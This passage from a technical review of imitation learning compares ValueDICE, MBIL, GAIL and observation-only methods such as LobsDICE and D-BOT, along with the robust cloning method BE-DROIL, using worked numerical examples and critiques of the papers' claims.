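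According to Mao and colleagues, the gradient at s keeps the learner close to recorded actions, and the corrected gradient at s' makes it more robust in unfamiliar states. They report strong results from a single expert trajectory, but ODICE did poorly in the MBIL experiments, and no published test has resolved the discrepancy.

### Falls and absorbing states

The cancellation in ValueDICE is complete only if the sum continues forever. If a fall ends the episode at step T, a term remains:

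nu_0 − gamma^T × nu_T.

Sun and colleagues identify this remainder as a source of bias. The bias matters most for a learner that falls early. With gamma at 0.99, 37 percent of nu_T remains in the sum if the episode ends after 100 steps, but about 0.004 percent if it ends after 1,000.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the change of variables assumes an ergodic chain, roughly one that keeps returning to all its states. A discounted problem requires less, because the flow constraint holds for every policy, including one that makes the robot fall and never get up. If the fallen robot stays in an absorbing state that repeats forever, T grows without limit and the remainder disappears. The bias comes from cutting the sum short, so adding an absorbing state helps only if the sum includes later visits to it.

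SoftDICE instead sets the value after termination to zero. This removes the remainder but can create the bias for or against early endings that *LS-IQ* corrects. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this bias explains SoftDICE's difficulty with Walker2d, where falls are common.

*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) trained ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from four sources, including policies trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. ValueDICE was sensitive to the source and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy. Early termination cannot explain these failures, because HalfCheetah episodes do not end when the robot falls.

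### When the two targets coincide

Suppose the learner and the expert have the same distribution of first state-action pairs, and their state-action chains have the same transition law at every pair they can reach. Then their pairs also have the same distribution at every later step. Their occupancy measures are discounted sums of these distributions, so they are equal too. The balance equation does not cover the first actions, so the match between them is a separate assumption.

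The reverse argument uses the transition occupancy, the discounted number of times that one state-action pair follows another. On the track, the expert's occupancy of (2, right) is 1.60, and its transition occupancy from (2, right) to (3, right) is 1.15. Dividing 1.15 by 1.60 gives 0.72, the chain's probability of moving from the first pair to the second. Two policies with equal transition occupancies therefore have equal transition laws at every pair they visit.

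When the match is imperfect, a small difference in occupancy can accompany a large difference in the transition law. Suppose an expert driver reaches a certain junction in 0.1 percent of discounted steps and always turns left there. If a learner always turns right and rejoins the route one step later, its transition law at the junction is entirely wrong, but its occupancy measure is off by only about 0.2 percent.

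If the expert uses memory, a learner can match its transition law or its occupancy measure without matching its risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that equal occupancy measures guarantee equal average rewards but not equal risk. For example, suppose the first part of a task gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expert then chooses a reward of 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1, so its total is always 1. A learner without memory can match the expert's occupancy measure by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its total also averages 1, but it is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

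Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some three-step tasks, every policy without memory misses the expert's distribution of total reward by at least 0.5 in earth-mover distance. In their example, the distance is 0.5 whatever probabilities the learner uses for its final choice. CKIL and MBIL also learn policies without memory, so they cannot avoid this error. Lazzati and Metelli propose letting the policy depend on the reward collected so far, and they show that knowing the transition law greatly reduces the number of demonstrations required. Their main algorithms assume that the reward is known.

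### How small errors accumulate

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose the learner's and the expert's state transition laws differ by at most epsilon in total variation at every state. If the learner and expert start together, one can pair their random outcomes so that they separate with probability at most epsilon at each step. After t steps, the chance that they have separated is at most t × epsilon. The average value of t, with discount weights, is gamma/(1 − gamma). The state occupancies, scaled to sum to 1, therefore differ by at most

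gamma × epsilon / (1 − gamma).

With gamma at 0.99, the multiplier is 99. A difference of 0.001 in the transition law could change the occupancies by almost 0.1.

Consider an expert that never falls and a learner that falls for good with probability 0.01 per step. The two transition laws differ by only 0.01, but the learner's discounted share of time upright is

0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.50.

The imitator spends about half its discounted time on the ground. If the task gives a point for each upright step, the imitator scores about half as much as the expert. The bound in this case is 0.99, about twice the actual difference. The bound is much closer when the fall probability is 0.001, at 0.099 compared with an actual difference of 0.090.

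A balance loss would barely reflect this learner's problem. Suppose the robot falls because of a wrong command that the expert never gives, and that in every recorded state the learner gives the right command with probability 0.99 instead of 1. With perfect density estimates, MBIL's dynamics loss is (log 0.99)², or about 0.0001 per tuple. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures is about 31 percent of its maximum, because half the learner's samples show a fallen robot and none of the expert's do.

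The balance loss is still informative about occupancy. The bound also holds if epsilon is the average difference over the states the expert visits, so close agreement on expert data does limit how far the learner can drift. The price is the multiplier of 99. An adversarial method measures the drift directly. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that GAIL's loss of reward is at most

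2 × sqrt(2) × R_max / (1 − gamma) × sqrt(Jensen-Shannon divergence),

where R_max is the largest reward per step. With gamma at 0.99 and R_max at 1, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to about 2.8 points out of a possible 100.

The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − gamma), whereas the usual worst-case bound for cloning grows in proportion to 1/(1 − gamma)². But the two bounds are stated in terms of different errors. Reducing the difference in occupancy to 0.01 is much harder than reducing the difference in each action's probability to 0.01, and GAIL needs a lot of interaction with the environment to do it.

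### What data from the learner add

GAIL trains on samples of the learner's own behaviour, which are not available when training with a balance loss. When a GAIL learner falls, the classifier soon labels fallen states as the learner's, and the policy then learns to avoid them. If the learner drifts to the edge of a road, its samples show where each command leads from there.

The benefit depends on the task. Li and colleagues gave ValueDICE one complete expert trajectory on standard simulated robots and compared its performance with and without access to the environment. The additional interaction made no noticeable difference, which fits their finding that a policy that copies the recorded actions well rarely leaves the recorded path on these tasks. They observe that these tasks do share one feature with the hardest theoretical examples, a bad absorbing state that a single wrong action can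 lead to.

Even when trained with interaction, an adversarial policy may fail far from the demonstrations. Han and colleagues trained GAIL and their own method, MPAIL, to drive a simulated vehicle to a goal about 14 metres away. Both learned from four expert trajectories that started within a metre of the same point. They then placed the vehicle at random positions and angles in a square 40 metres wide. MPAIL reached the goal from many more places than GAIL.

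After training, GAIL discards its classifier and keeps the policy. MPAIL instead keeps the learned cost, simulates many possible command sequences with an approximate model of the vehicle, and chooses those with low cost. A learned value function estimates the cost beyond its three-metre planning range. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the learned cost, because MPAIL also had a vehicle model that the GAIL policy lacked. Han and colleagues also used one recorded trajectory to train a real robot to navigate, with the practice runs done in a simulator.

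A learner can also train in a learned transition model instead of the real environment. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proposes training this model with a GAIL-style classifier, so that the effect of model error grows only linearly with the effective length of the task. The guarantee applies to policies that stay reasonably close to the one that collected the data, so it would be of little use to a balance method whose learner had departed from the expert's behaviour.

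### MBIL's advantages and the cost of two density models

Agrawal and colleagues claim several advantages for MBIL over the DICE methods, including that it does not assume a stationary distribution. Discounted matching does not strictly need one either, if absorbing states are handled correctly. In practice, the advantage of MBIL is that programmers have fewer ways to mishandle the end of an episode. But because MBIL has no state values, its loss does not account for the harm a fall does.

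MBIL also has no discount factor to choose. In a discounted objective with gamma at 0.99, step 500 of a trajectory gets less than 1 percent of the first step's weight. Kostrikov and colleagues compensate by treating every recorded state as a possible initial state. MBIL weights all tuples equally without this adjustment. The discount may matter little in the strictly batch setting. When Li and colleagues set it to zero, which removes the next state from ValueDICE's objective, the method still beat cloning without weight decay.

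MBIL's most useful advantage is probably its simpler optimisation. In a max-min problem, the policy and nu keep changing in response to each other, and training may never settle. MBIL fits its density models once, then minimises an ordinary loss whose batch gradients are unbiased for those fixed models. However, distribution matching does not always require a max-min problem. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) fits a density model to the expert's state-action pairs and uses the log density as a fixed reward. It adds a bonus for visiting varied states and actions, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. This avoids training against a classifier, but the learner must still act in the environment.

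MBIL has a simpler loss than ValueDICE but a harder estimation problem. For HalfCheetah, ValueDICE's function nu takes 23 numbers, the state and the motor commands, and returns a single number. MBIL's model of the expert's chain takes the same 23 numbers and must estimate a probability density over the next state and motor commands, which are another 23. Its transition model estimates a density over the 17 numbers of the next state. ValueDICE needs only the ratio between two distributions, and nu can adapt as the policy changes. MBIL's density models stay fixed, so later training cannot correct their errors.

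Kim and colleagues write of their own approach that taking the action probabilities directly from a density model of the expert's data is another form of cloning and does not solve compounding errors. This also applies to MBIL, whose density ratio reduces to an estimate of the expert's action probabilities when its two models give the same dynamics. Kim and colleagues' method addresses compounding errors by running the learner and rewarding it for returning to places the expert often visits.

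MBIL also needs recordings of consecutive steps, because the tuples in its dynamics loss include the expert's next action. A log of isolated transitions (s,a,s') lacks that action, so MBIL could not compute the loss, though cloning could still use every recorded state-action pair. ValueDICE also failed on isolated transitions when Li and colleagues gave it ten expert trajectories but kept only one transition in 20. It failed even with access to the environment, while *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, an adversarial method that reuses old learner data, still worked. They attribute the failure to ValueDICE's unstable optimisation, which would not affect MBIL.

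## Matching the state chain when the expert's actions are not recorded

Some recordings contain no actions. A video of a person shows the path of the hand but not the muscle forces that moved it. A robot arm would have little use for those forces anyway, but it might be able to use the path. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for learning from such recordings, lists the ability to learn from an expert with a different body as one of the main advantages of the approach.

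Without recorded actions, a learner cannot estimate P(s',a'|s,a), so neither CKIL nor MBIL can run. It can still estimate the state chain, P(s'|s), but the state form of the balance equation then has two unknowns, the policy and the transition law. The learner therefore needs more information about what its actions do, which it can get by practising in the environment or from recordings of other agents whose actions are known. Either source takes the problem outside the strictly batch setting. Even with a known transition law, the state chain determines the policy only if the actions have sufficiently different effects.

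### Matching predicted trajectories

An early method trained a robot to reproduce the expert's path with the help of a learned model of its own dynamics. Englert, Paraschos and colleagues (2013), in *Model-based Imitation Learning by Probabilistic Trajectory Matching*, describe the expert's state at each time step by a Gaussian distribution, estimated from several demonstrations. The robot then learns as follows:

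1. Send random commands to the robot and record what happens.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and command, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Use the model to predict a Gaussian distribution of states at every time step under the current policy.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the KL divergence between the expert's Gaussian and the learner's, added up over all time steps.
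5. Run the new policy on the robot, add the data and go back to step 2.

In one test, the learner had to swing up and balance a simulated double pendulum after seeing five demonstrations. It needed about 33 seconds of experience to succeed roughly 95 percent of the time. The same learning procedure needed about 50 seconds when it used a hand-designed cost function instead of demonstrations.

The sum in step 4 treats each time step separately, so it can miss differences in how the robots move from one state to the next. Suppose two robots, an expert and a learner, patrol two rooms, and each starts in a random room. The expert changes rooms with probability 0.1 at each step, and the learner does so with probability 0.9. At every step, each robot is equally likely to be in either room, so the divergence is zero. Their state occupancies are also equal. But the expert stays in a room for ten steps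 on average, while the learner usually leaves after one. The pendulum is less prone to this problem because its state includes the speed of each joint, which indicates where it is about to go.

### Matching pairs of states

The two robots differ in their pairs of consecutive states. The expert is in the same room at both steps in 90 percent of its pairs, while the learner is in only 10 percent. If two policies have the same distribution of pairs (s,s'), they also have the same state chain on the states they visit.

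GAIfO, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018), adapts GAIL to this setting by giving the classifier pairs of consecutive states instead of state-action pairs. In the patrol example, the best classifier gives a 10 percent probability that a pair came from the learner if the robot stays put, and 90 percent if it changes rooms. The learner is therefore rewarded for staying. Like GAIL, GAIfO needs fresh samples of the learner's behaviour.

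Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *LobsDICE*, replace these samples with a fixed dataset from other agents, who may be unskilled but whose actions are recorded. LobsDICE minimises

KL(learner's state pairs, expert's state pairs) + alpha × KL(learner's state-action pairs, other agents' state-action pairs).

The second term keeps the learner close to actions whose effects the data show. LobsDICE searches over occupancy measures rather than policies, and it imposes two constraints. One is the flow constraint. The other is

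sum over a of rho(s,a) T(s'|s,a) = rho(s,s'),

which is the state form of the balance equation multiplied by the occupancy of s. The whole problem reduces to minimising one convex function, so it avoids the unstable max-min training of ValueDICE. But the other agents must have made every transition that the expert makes, at least occasionally. If none of them ever went through a certain door, LobsDICE could not learn to follow the expert through it.

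IOSTOM, by Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2025), leaves actions out of the main training objective. It first learns which state should come next, which is in effect a state chain of its own, and then infers which actions would produce those transitions. Pham and colleagues report that it substantially outperforms earlier offline methods and makes better use of limited data.

PW-DICE, from *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023), compares only how often the learner and expert visit each state, so it can miss differences like the one in the patrol example. But in the paper's own tests on small problems, PW-DICE came closer to the expert than LobsDICE did, even when measured by the distribution of state pairs, the more informative target that LobsDICE tries to match.

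Matching states alone can also be better when the learner cannot make the expert's moves. A robot with half the expert's top speed can follow the same route, but it can't cover the same distance in one step. Burnwal and colleagues note that this is why methods for experts with different dynamics usually match state occupancy.

### Running two chains side by side

D-BOT, which Sergio Calo, Amy Zhang and two colleagues published in September 2026 in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, compares whole chains. If the expert's chain and the learner's chain run at the same time, each step has a cost c(x,y), where x is the expert's state and y is the learner's. A coupling links the two chains' random outcomes without changing either chain's own probabilities. The distance between the chains is the lowest average discounted cost that any coupling can achieve.

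A coupling is permitted only if neither chain's next move depends on the other's future. Suppose an expert driver picks the left or right lane at random one step before a junction, then takes the matching road. The learner stays in the middle lane and picks a road at random at the junction. If the expert's lane could depend on the learner's later choice, the cars would always take the same road and be apart for only one step. Without this foresight, they end up on different roads half the time. With gamma at 0.9 and a cost of 1 for each step the cars are in different places, the discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − gamma, is 0.09 with foresight and about 0.50 without. The distance therefore depends on when each driver commits to a road.

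*Bicausal Optimal Transport for Markov Chains via Dynamic Programming* (2020) treats the search for the best such coupling as a control problem. The discounted cost from states x and y satisfies

V(x,y) = c(x,y) + gamma × minimum over couplings of the average of V(x',y').

Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, proved that this distance is the same as the bisimulation metric, which computer scientists developed separately to measure how differently two systems behave. The metric's cost is usually the difference between the two states' rewards. An imitator does not know the reward, so the programmer must choose another cost, such as the physical distance between the states.

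In the patrol example, let the cost be 1 when the robots are in different rooms and 0 otherwise. If they are together, the expert stays with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.1. The best coupling keeps them together with probability 0.2, half of it from steps when both stay and half from steps when both change. If they are apart, it can always reunite them, because whenever the expert stays, the learner can change, and the other way round. This gives two equations:

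V(together) = 0.9 × [0.2 × V(together) + 0.8 × V(apart)]

V(apart) = 1 + 0.9 × V(together)

The solution is V(together) = 4.19 and V(apart) = 4.77. If the robots start together, the distance is 4.19, or 0.42 after multiplying by 1 − gamma. Even with the best coupling, the robots spend 42 percent of their discounted time apart. The table repeats the calculation for other learners:

| Learner's probability of changing rooms | Share of time in each room | Distance from the expert |
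|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

Unlike a one-step loss, the distance also reflects how errors accumulate. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and the cost is 1 whenever only one of the learner and the expert is upright. Then the learner that falls permanently with probability 0.01 per step is at a distance of about 0.50 from an expert that never falls, which is half the maximum.

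### From a linear program to a gradient

The equation for V requires the transition laws of both chains. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025), in *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, avoid this by writing the problem as a linear program that needs only observed transitions. Its main unknown is mu(x,y,x',y'), the share of discounted time in which the expert goes from x to x' while the learner goes from y to y'. The program minimises the sum of mu(x,y,x',y') × c(x,y) under three sets of constraints:

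- The flow constraint must hold for the two chains as a pair.
- For the expert, the sum over y' of mu(x,y,x',y') must equal rho_E(x,x') × w_E(y|x).
- For the learner, the sum over x' of mu(x,y,x',y') must equal rho_L(y,y') × w_L(x|y).

Here rho_E and rho_L are the discounted transition frequencies of the expert's and learner's chains. The program's variables also include w_L(x|y), the probability that the expert is in x when the learner is in y, and w_E(y|x), the probability that the learner is in y when the expert is in x. The last two constraints rule out foresight. Given that the learner is in y, for example, the expert's current state must give no further information about where the learner goes next.

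The SOMCOT algorithm solves this program approximately. Each iteration takes one transition from each chain and slightly adjusts the unknowns and a set of multipliers, one for each constraint. A multiplier measures how much the program's minimum value would change if its constraint shifted slightly.

D-BOT's main result is that these multipliers also show how to improve the policy. If m(x,y,y') is the multiplier on the learner's constraint, a small change in the policy changes the distance by

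−(sum over x, y and y' of w_L(x|y) × m(x,y,y') × change in rho_L(y,y')).

A change in the policy also changes the best coupling, but by the envelope theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the change in the coupling has no first-order effect on the distance. D-BOT can therefore treat w_L and m as constants.

This turns imitation into reinforcement learning. To reduce the distance, the learner should make a transition from y to y' more often when the following reward is high:

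r(y,y') = sum over x of w_L(x|y) × m(x,y,y').

The paper's formula for the reward has the opposite sign. This does not fit its own gradient formula and would push the learner away from the expert, so it is probably a misprint. The imitation algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Run SOMCOT on transitions from the expert and the current policy until it converges.
3. Calculate the reward for each transition from w_L and m.
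4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning with this reward held fixed.
5. Go back to step 2.

For a patrol robot that changes rooms half the time, the reward for staying is about 0.25 higher than the reward for changing. When the robot changes rooms with probability 0.11, close to the expert's 0.1, the gap is about 2.8. If the learner changes rooms less often than the expert, changing earns the higher reward.

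The paper says that step 4 must run until the policy converges. Taken literally, this would make the learner overshoot when the expert acts at random. Suppose the patrol robots can either stay or change rooms, and both actions always succeed. When staying earns more, the policy that maximises the fixed reward never changes rooms, whereas the expert does so in a tenth of its steps. Small policy updates would avoid this overshoot. The paper reports that the distance fell steadily in its experiments, which suggests that something limited the updates there. Even small updates have to shrink near the solution, because in this example the distance has a sharp corner at the expert's policy. The slope is about 3.2 on one side and −3.2 on the other, so the gradient does not approach zero as the learner gets closer.

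### The five-state experiment

*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* first tests the gradient on a simpler problem, recovering the drift of a random walk over 16 states. The estimate started at −2, rose steadily during training, and ended slightly above the correct value of 1.5. The paper attributes the overshoot to errors in SOMCOT's estimates.

The imitation test uses a chain of five states with random transitions and four actions: left, right, stay and jump to the start. The expert mostly goes right. One version of the expert sometimes chooses other actions at random, and the other is deterministic. The learner receives pairs of consecutive states from the expert, without actions. As in the patrol example, the cost is 0 if the two states are the same and 1 otherwise.

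The baselines were IOSTOM and PW-DICE. D-BOT reduced both the distance it trains on and the KL divergence between the learner's policy and the expert's, and the paper reports that D-BOT did better than the baselines when the expert was random. The scores appear only in plots. The KL divergence is the more convincing measure because D-BOT does not train on it directly, but it is an imperfect test of chain matching if some actions have the same effect. For example, if the start is the leftmost state, a learner in that state would get much the same result from jumping to the start as from staying put.

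The paper concludes that D-BOT captures structure that state occupancy cannot. That could explain an advantage over PW-DICE, but IOSTOM matches pairs of states, which already gives the expert's state chain when the match is exact. D-BOT also updates its policy with samples of the learner's current behaviour, while both baselines are designed for fixed datasets, so fresh data could account for some of its lead. A comparison with GAIfO, which also uses fresh data and differs mainly in how it measures the mismatch, would have been more informative.

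The experiment also did not use one of the distance's potential advantages, because its 0-or-1 cost counts every mismatch equally. With a cost based on physical distance, a learner one state away from the expert would score better than one four states away.

### Size, accuracy and guarantees

The unknown mu has one entry for every combination of two expert states and two learner states. Five states give 625 entries. The 15 by 15 grid that Agrawal and colleagues used for MountainCar would give about 2.6 billion, or roughly 20 gigabytes, and SOMCOT's calculations grow at the same rate. The D-BOT paper puts the limit at a few hundred states. Larger or continuous problems would need neural networks in place of the tables, and according to the paper, these would probably be difficult to train stably. The simulated robots in the MBIL experiments are therefore far beyond what the current algorithm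 can handle.

SOMCOT's guarantee also requires many iterations. Calo and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, an error of at most epsilon takes about

(expert states) × (learner states) × (expert states + learner states) / epsilon²

iterations. For 225 states in each chain and an error of 0.1, that is more than two billion. This is an upper bound, and a particular problem may need far fewer. D-BOT can also save time by starting each run of SOMCOT from the previous solution, since the policy changes only a little between rounds.

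Stopping SOMCOT early biases the gradient, because the gradient formula is exact only at the linear program's true solution. The paper finds that this bias is proportional to the remaining error. It suggests updating the policy and the linear program together in a single loop, but does not yet develop this version.

D-BOT is also not guaranteed to find the best policy, even if step 2 is solved perfectly. The paper attributes this to the complicated way a policy determines its transition frequencies. It also states that the distance is a convex function of those frequencies, but the patrol example contradicts this. The transition frequencies of a learner that changes rooms half the time are the average of those for learners with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If the distance were convex, this learner's distance could be at most the average of the other two, 0 and 0.42, which is 0.21, but it is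 0.36. Convexity fails because the learner's constraint multiplies rho_L by w_L, which is also unknown. In this example, the distance still falls all the way to the expert's policy, so gradient descent would work, but in general it could get stuck.

### Why the reward comes back

Agrawal and colleagues present chain matching as a way to imitate without inferring a reward. D-BOT also matches a chain, but it computes a reward and uses reinforcement learning in every round. The other methods for missing actions also use a reward or something like one. Englert uses a sum of divergences as the cost in a reinforcement learning problem, GAIfO gets a reward from its classifier, and LobsDICE scores each pair of states by how much more common it is in the expert's data than in the other agents'.

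D-BOT's reward depends on the learner's current policy, so it does not explain the expert's behaviour. Depending on that policy, the patrol robot's reward for staying can be higher or lower than its reward for changing, even though the expert's policy is fixed. The reward therefore lacks the main benefits of inverse reinforcement learning. It does not reveal the expert's goals, and there is no reason to expect it to remain useful in a new environment.

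CKIL and MBIL avoid rewards because the log shows which action the expert took, and because their losses look only one step ahead. A one-step loss is also possible without the expert's actions. If recordings from other agents provide an estimate T̂ of the transition law, the learner can choose the policy that makes the expert's transitions most probable, by maximising the average of

log(sum over a of pi(a|s) T̂(s'|s,a)).

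On the three-cell track, with accurate estimates, this gives the expert's probability of 0.9 for commanding right in cell 2. It needs no reward, no reinforcement learning and no practice in the environment. But it evaluates the policy only in states the expert visited, so covariate shift is a problem again. The reward in D-BOT lets the learner judge an action, even in states the expert never reached, by where it leads many steps later.

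## When the dynamics change after training

An induced chain depends on both the policy and the dynamics, so the same policy can produce different chains in different environments. Suppose a robot has two actions, A and C, which move it right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the expert chooses them equally often. The robot moves right half the time. If wear lowers A's probability of moving the robot right to 0.6, the same policy moves it right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

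The learner can keep choosing A and C equally often, as the expert did, or it can try to restore the old movement. Restoring it requires

0.6 × pi(A) + 0.1 × (1 − pi(A)) = 0.5,

so the learner would have to choose A with probability 0.8. Sometimes no policy can restore the old chain. If the expert's robot had moved right with probability 0.7, the learner could not match it after the change, because even choosing A every time gives only 0.6.

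### Copying the actions or the movement

Whether it is better to reproduce the expert's actions or their results depends on the task. On an icy road, a driver who repeats the steering and braking from a dry road may miss the bend, so following the recorded path is safer. But if a new group of patients responds less well to a drug, restoring the old recovery rate might require a dangerous dose.

This approach can restore only the state chain. The state-action chain determines T(s'|s,a), which does not depend on the policy, so no policy can reproduce the old state-action chain once T changes.

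Burnwal and colleagues note that a robot's dynamics may differ from the expert's because of mechanical faults, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. Several methods then try to copy the expert's movement. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) trains the learner to follow the expert's sequence of states as closely as it can. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) handles expert moves that the learner cannot make by training an intermediate "advisor" policy to get as close as possible to the expert's next state. The learner then imitates the advisor. The distance that D-BOT minimises can also compare chains from two different MDPs, so it can rank policies even when none of them matches the expert.

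These methods need some information about what the learner's actions do under the new dynamics. BE-DROIL, which Agrawal and colleagues released in November 2025, has only expert recordings from the original environment. It therefore copies the expert's actions and tries to make the resulting policy reliable under a range of possible dynamics.

### A worst case over possible dynamics

BE-DROIL starts from the original transition law and considers every law close to it. For each state and action, the new distribution over next states may differ from the old one by at most rho' in total variation. An imaginary adversary picks the law in this set that makes the learner look worst, and the learner chooses its policy to minimise

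the maximum over T of [average of L(pi(·|s), pi_D(·|s)) over states s drawn from d_T].

L is the imitation loss, and d_T is the expert's occupancy measure under the dynamics T, scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the wheels of the robot on the three-cell track start to slip more, so that a command works with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. This changes the next-state distribution by 0.2 in total variation distance. With gamma at 0.9, the expert's share of discounted time in cell 1 rises from 15 to 19 percent. If the learner copies the expert badly in cell 1, those mistakes count about 25 percent more.

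The worst law within a distance of 0.2 is much less plausible. It raises the share of time in cell 1 to 39 percent, partly by making the robot jump there from the dock a fifth of the time. The total variation limit allows this jump because it restricts only how much probability moves, regardless of how far the robot travels in one step.

If the learner copies the expert perfectly in every state, its loss is zero whatever the adversary does. The ideal solution is therefore the expert's own policy, as in behavioural cloning, and robustness affects only where an imperfect learner makes its mistakes. In the example with A and C, BE-DROIL would still choose the two actions equally often, and the weakened robot would move right with probability 0.35.

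### From transition laws to visit counts

The learner cannot sample from the adversary's dynamics. Agrawal and colleagues therefore replace the set of transition laws with a set of occupancy measures over triplets (s,a,s'). They prove that if each transition distribution changes by at most rho', the expert's triplet occupancy changes by at most

rho' / (1 − gamma).

The proof adds two effects. The expert's distribution over state-action pairs can shift by at most gamma × rho'/(1 − gamma), because small differences between two chains accumulate. The final move from (s,a) to s' adds at most rho'.

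The bound is often loose. In the slipping example it equals 2, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1 and the expert's distribution over cells shifts by only 0.055. With gamma at 0.99, the bound is uninformative once rho' reaches 0.01. In practice, the user directly sets rho, the limit on the change in occupancy. At the same gamma, a rho of 0.5 is guaranteed to cover only changes of up to 0.005 in each transition distribution.

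Triplets also remove the unknown dynamics from the flow constraint. For state-action pairs the constraint contains T, but for triplets it becomes

sum over s' of d(s,a,s') = pi_D(a|s) × [(1 − gamma) × mu(s) + gamma × (total of d over triplets that end in s)],

where mu(s) is the probability of starting in s. This is the constraint that Agrawal and colleagues call the balance equation, and the factor pi_D(a|s) builds in the expert's policy. Any d that satisfies it is the expert's occupancy measure under some dynamics, which one can recover by dividing d(s,a,s') by d(s,a).

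The constraint is the main difference between BE-DROIL and distributionally robust behavioural cloning (DRBC), which Panaganti, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning* (2023). According to Agrawal and colleagues, DRBC's adversary can choose any distribution within the limit, including ones the expert could not produce. Suppose four equally common states have imitation losses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, which average 0.325. With a limit of 0.25, DRBC's adversary moves all the weight from the first state to the last, which raises the average to 0.575. BE-DROIL's adversary can add weight to the last state only if the expert arrives there more often from other states.

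### Weighting the recorded transitions

The adversary's problem still involves unknown occupancy measures. Agrawal and colleagues rewrite it in terms of weights on the recorded transitions:

w(s,a,s') = d_T(s,a,s') / d_old(s,a,s'),

where d_old is the expert's occupancy measure in the original environment. If the wheels grip with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, for example, a recorded slip after a command to go right in cell 2 gets a weight of about 2.2, and a successful move to the dock gets about 0.8.

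To find the worst weights, they use the dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a multiplier. Q(s,a) is the multiplier on the flow constraint, and tau is the multiplier on the limit rho. Each recorded transition then has a score,

e(s,a,s') = L(s) + gamma × average of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a),

where a' follows the expert's policy. Q works like a forecast of the learner's future imitation loss along the expert's path. The score is positive when a transition leads somewhere worse than the forecast, and the adversary makes such transitions more common.

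The limit rho applies to a smoothed version of total variation, which gives a formula for the weights:

w = max(0, 1 + artanh(2e/tau)).

A score of zero gives a weight of 1. A score of 0.4 × tau gives 2.1, and any score below about −0.38 × tau gives zero. The weight grows without limit as the score approaches half of tau, so tau has to stay large compared with the scores.

Training repeats three steps:

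1. Calculate the scores and weights for a batch of recorded transitions.
2. Adjust Q and tau to minimise (1 − gamma) × average of Q(s0,a0) + rho × tau + average of [w × e − tau × f(w)], where f(w) = ½ log cosh(w − 1) defines the smoothed distance.
3. Adjust the policy to minimise the average of w × L(s).

The paper's final version of the second formula has rho instead of tau before f(w). This does not follow from the preceding derivation and is probably a misprint. The group's next paper has tau there.

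The third step is behavioural cloning with unequal weights. Unlike MBIL, BE-DROIL uses no density models and does not compare the learner's chain with the expert's.

### What reweighting cannot do

Weights can make recorded transitions more or less common, but they cannot add new ones. This rules out implausible jumps, such as the one from the dock to cell 1, but also any real change in the dynamics that would take the expert to states missing from the recordings. For example, if a heavier robot leans further than the expert's robot ever did, no weighting of the old recordings includes that posture.

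The restriction is especially severe in a deterministic simulator, where each state-action pair has only one recorded successor. The adversary cannot change where a pair leads, and the flow constraint then fixes how often the expert visits each state. The exact solution is a set of fixed weights that do not depend on the learner's mistakes, so the method reduces to ordinary cloning with those weights. Agrawal and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it applies to their tests because the simulated robots are almost deterministic. A neural network satisfies the flow constraint only approximately, which leaves the adversary some freedom.

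The theoretical guarantee does not cover those tests either. If a slight increase in gravity moves the robot's next state from one exact point to another, the total variation distance between the two transition laws is 1, however close the points are, so any useful value of rho' excludes this change. A distance that depended on how far the state moved would describe such changes better.

### Tests on altered robots

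Agrawal and colleagues compared BE-DROIL with plain cloning and DRBC on the same four robots as MBIL, but with more data: 2,000 expert samples for Hopper, 3,000 for HalfCheetah, 6,000 for Walker2d and 8,000 for Ant. They trained each policy on recordings from the standard simulator, then ran it for 100 episodes under each altered condition.

| Robot | Altered properties | Result for BE-DROIL |
|---|---|---|
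| Hopper | Gravity, joint damping, thigh stiffness | High scores, with a gradual decline under extreme changes |
| Ant | Ankle and hip stiffness, actuator range | Nearly constant scores |
| Walker2d | Gravity, actuator range, foot damping | Most stable of the three methods |
| HalfCheetah | Back stiffness, joint damping, friction | Best under stiffness changes, steeper declines under damping and friction |

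Cloning's scores fell sharply on all four robots, and DRBC's usually fell more slowly. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to tuning, because DRBC had its own learning rate and limit for each robot, while BE-DROIL used settings chosen on Ant for all four. They report that in preliminary runs, small adjustments to the learning rate and rho largely closed the gap.

Using one configuration was a fair restriction, but a user with only recordings from the original environment could not tune rho by testing policies under changed dynamics. The paper also mentions no repeated training runs, so the reported spread reflects differences between test episodes. Another training run might give a noticeably better or worse policy.

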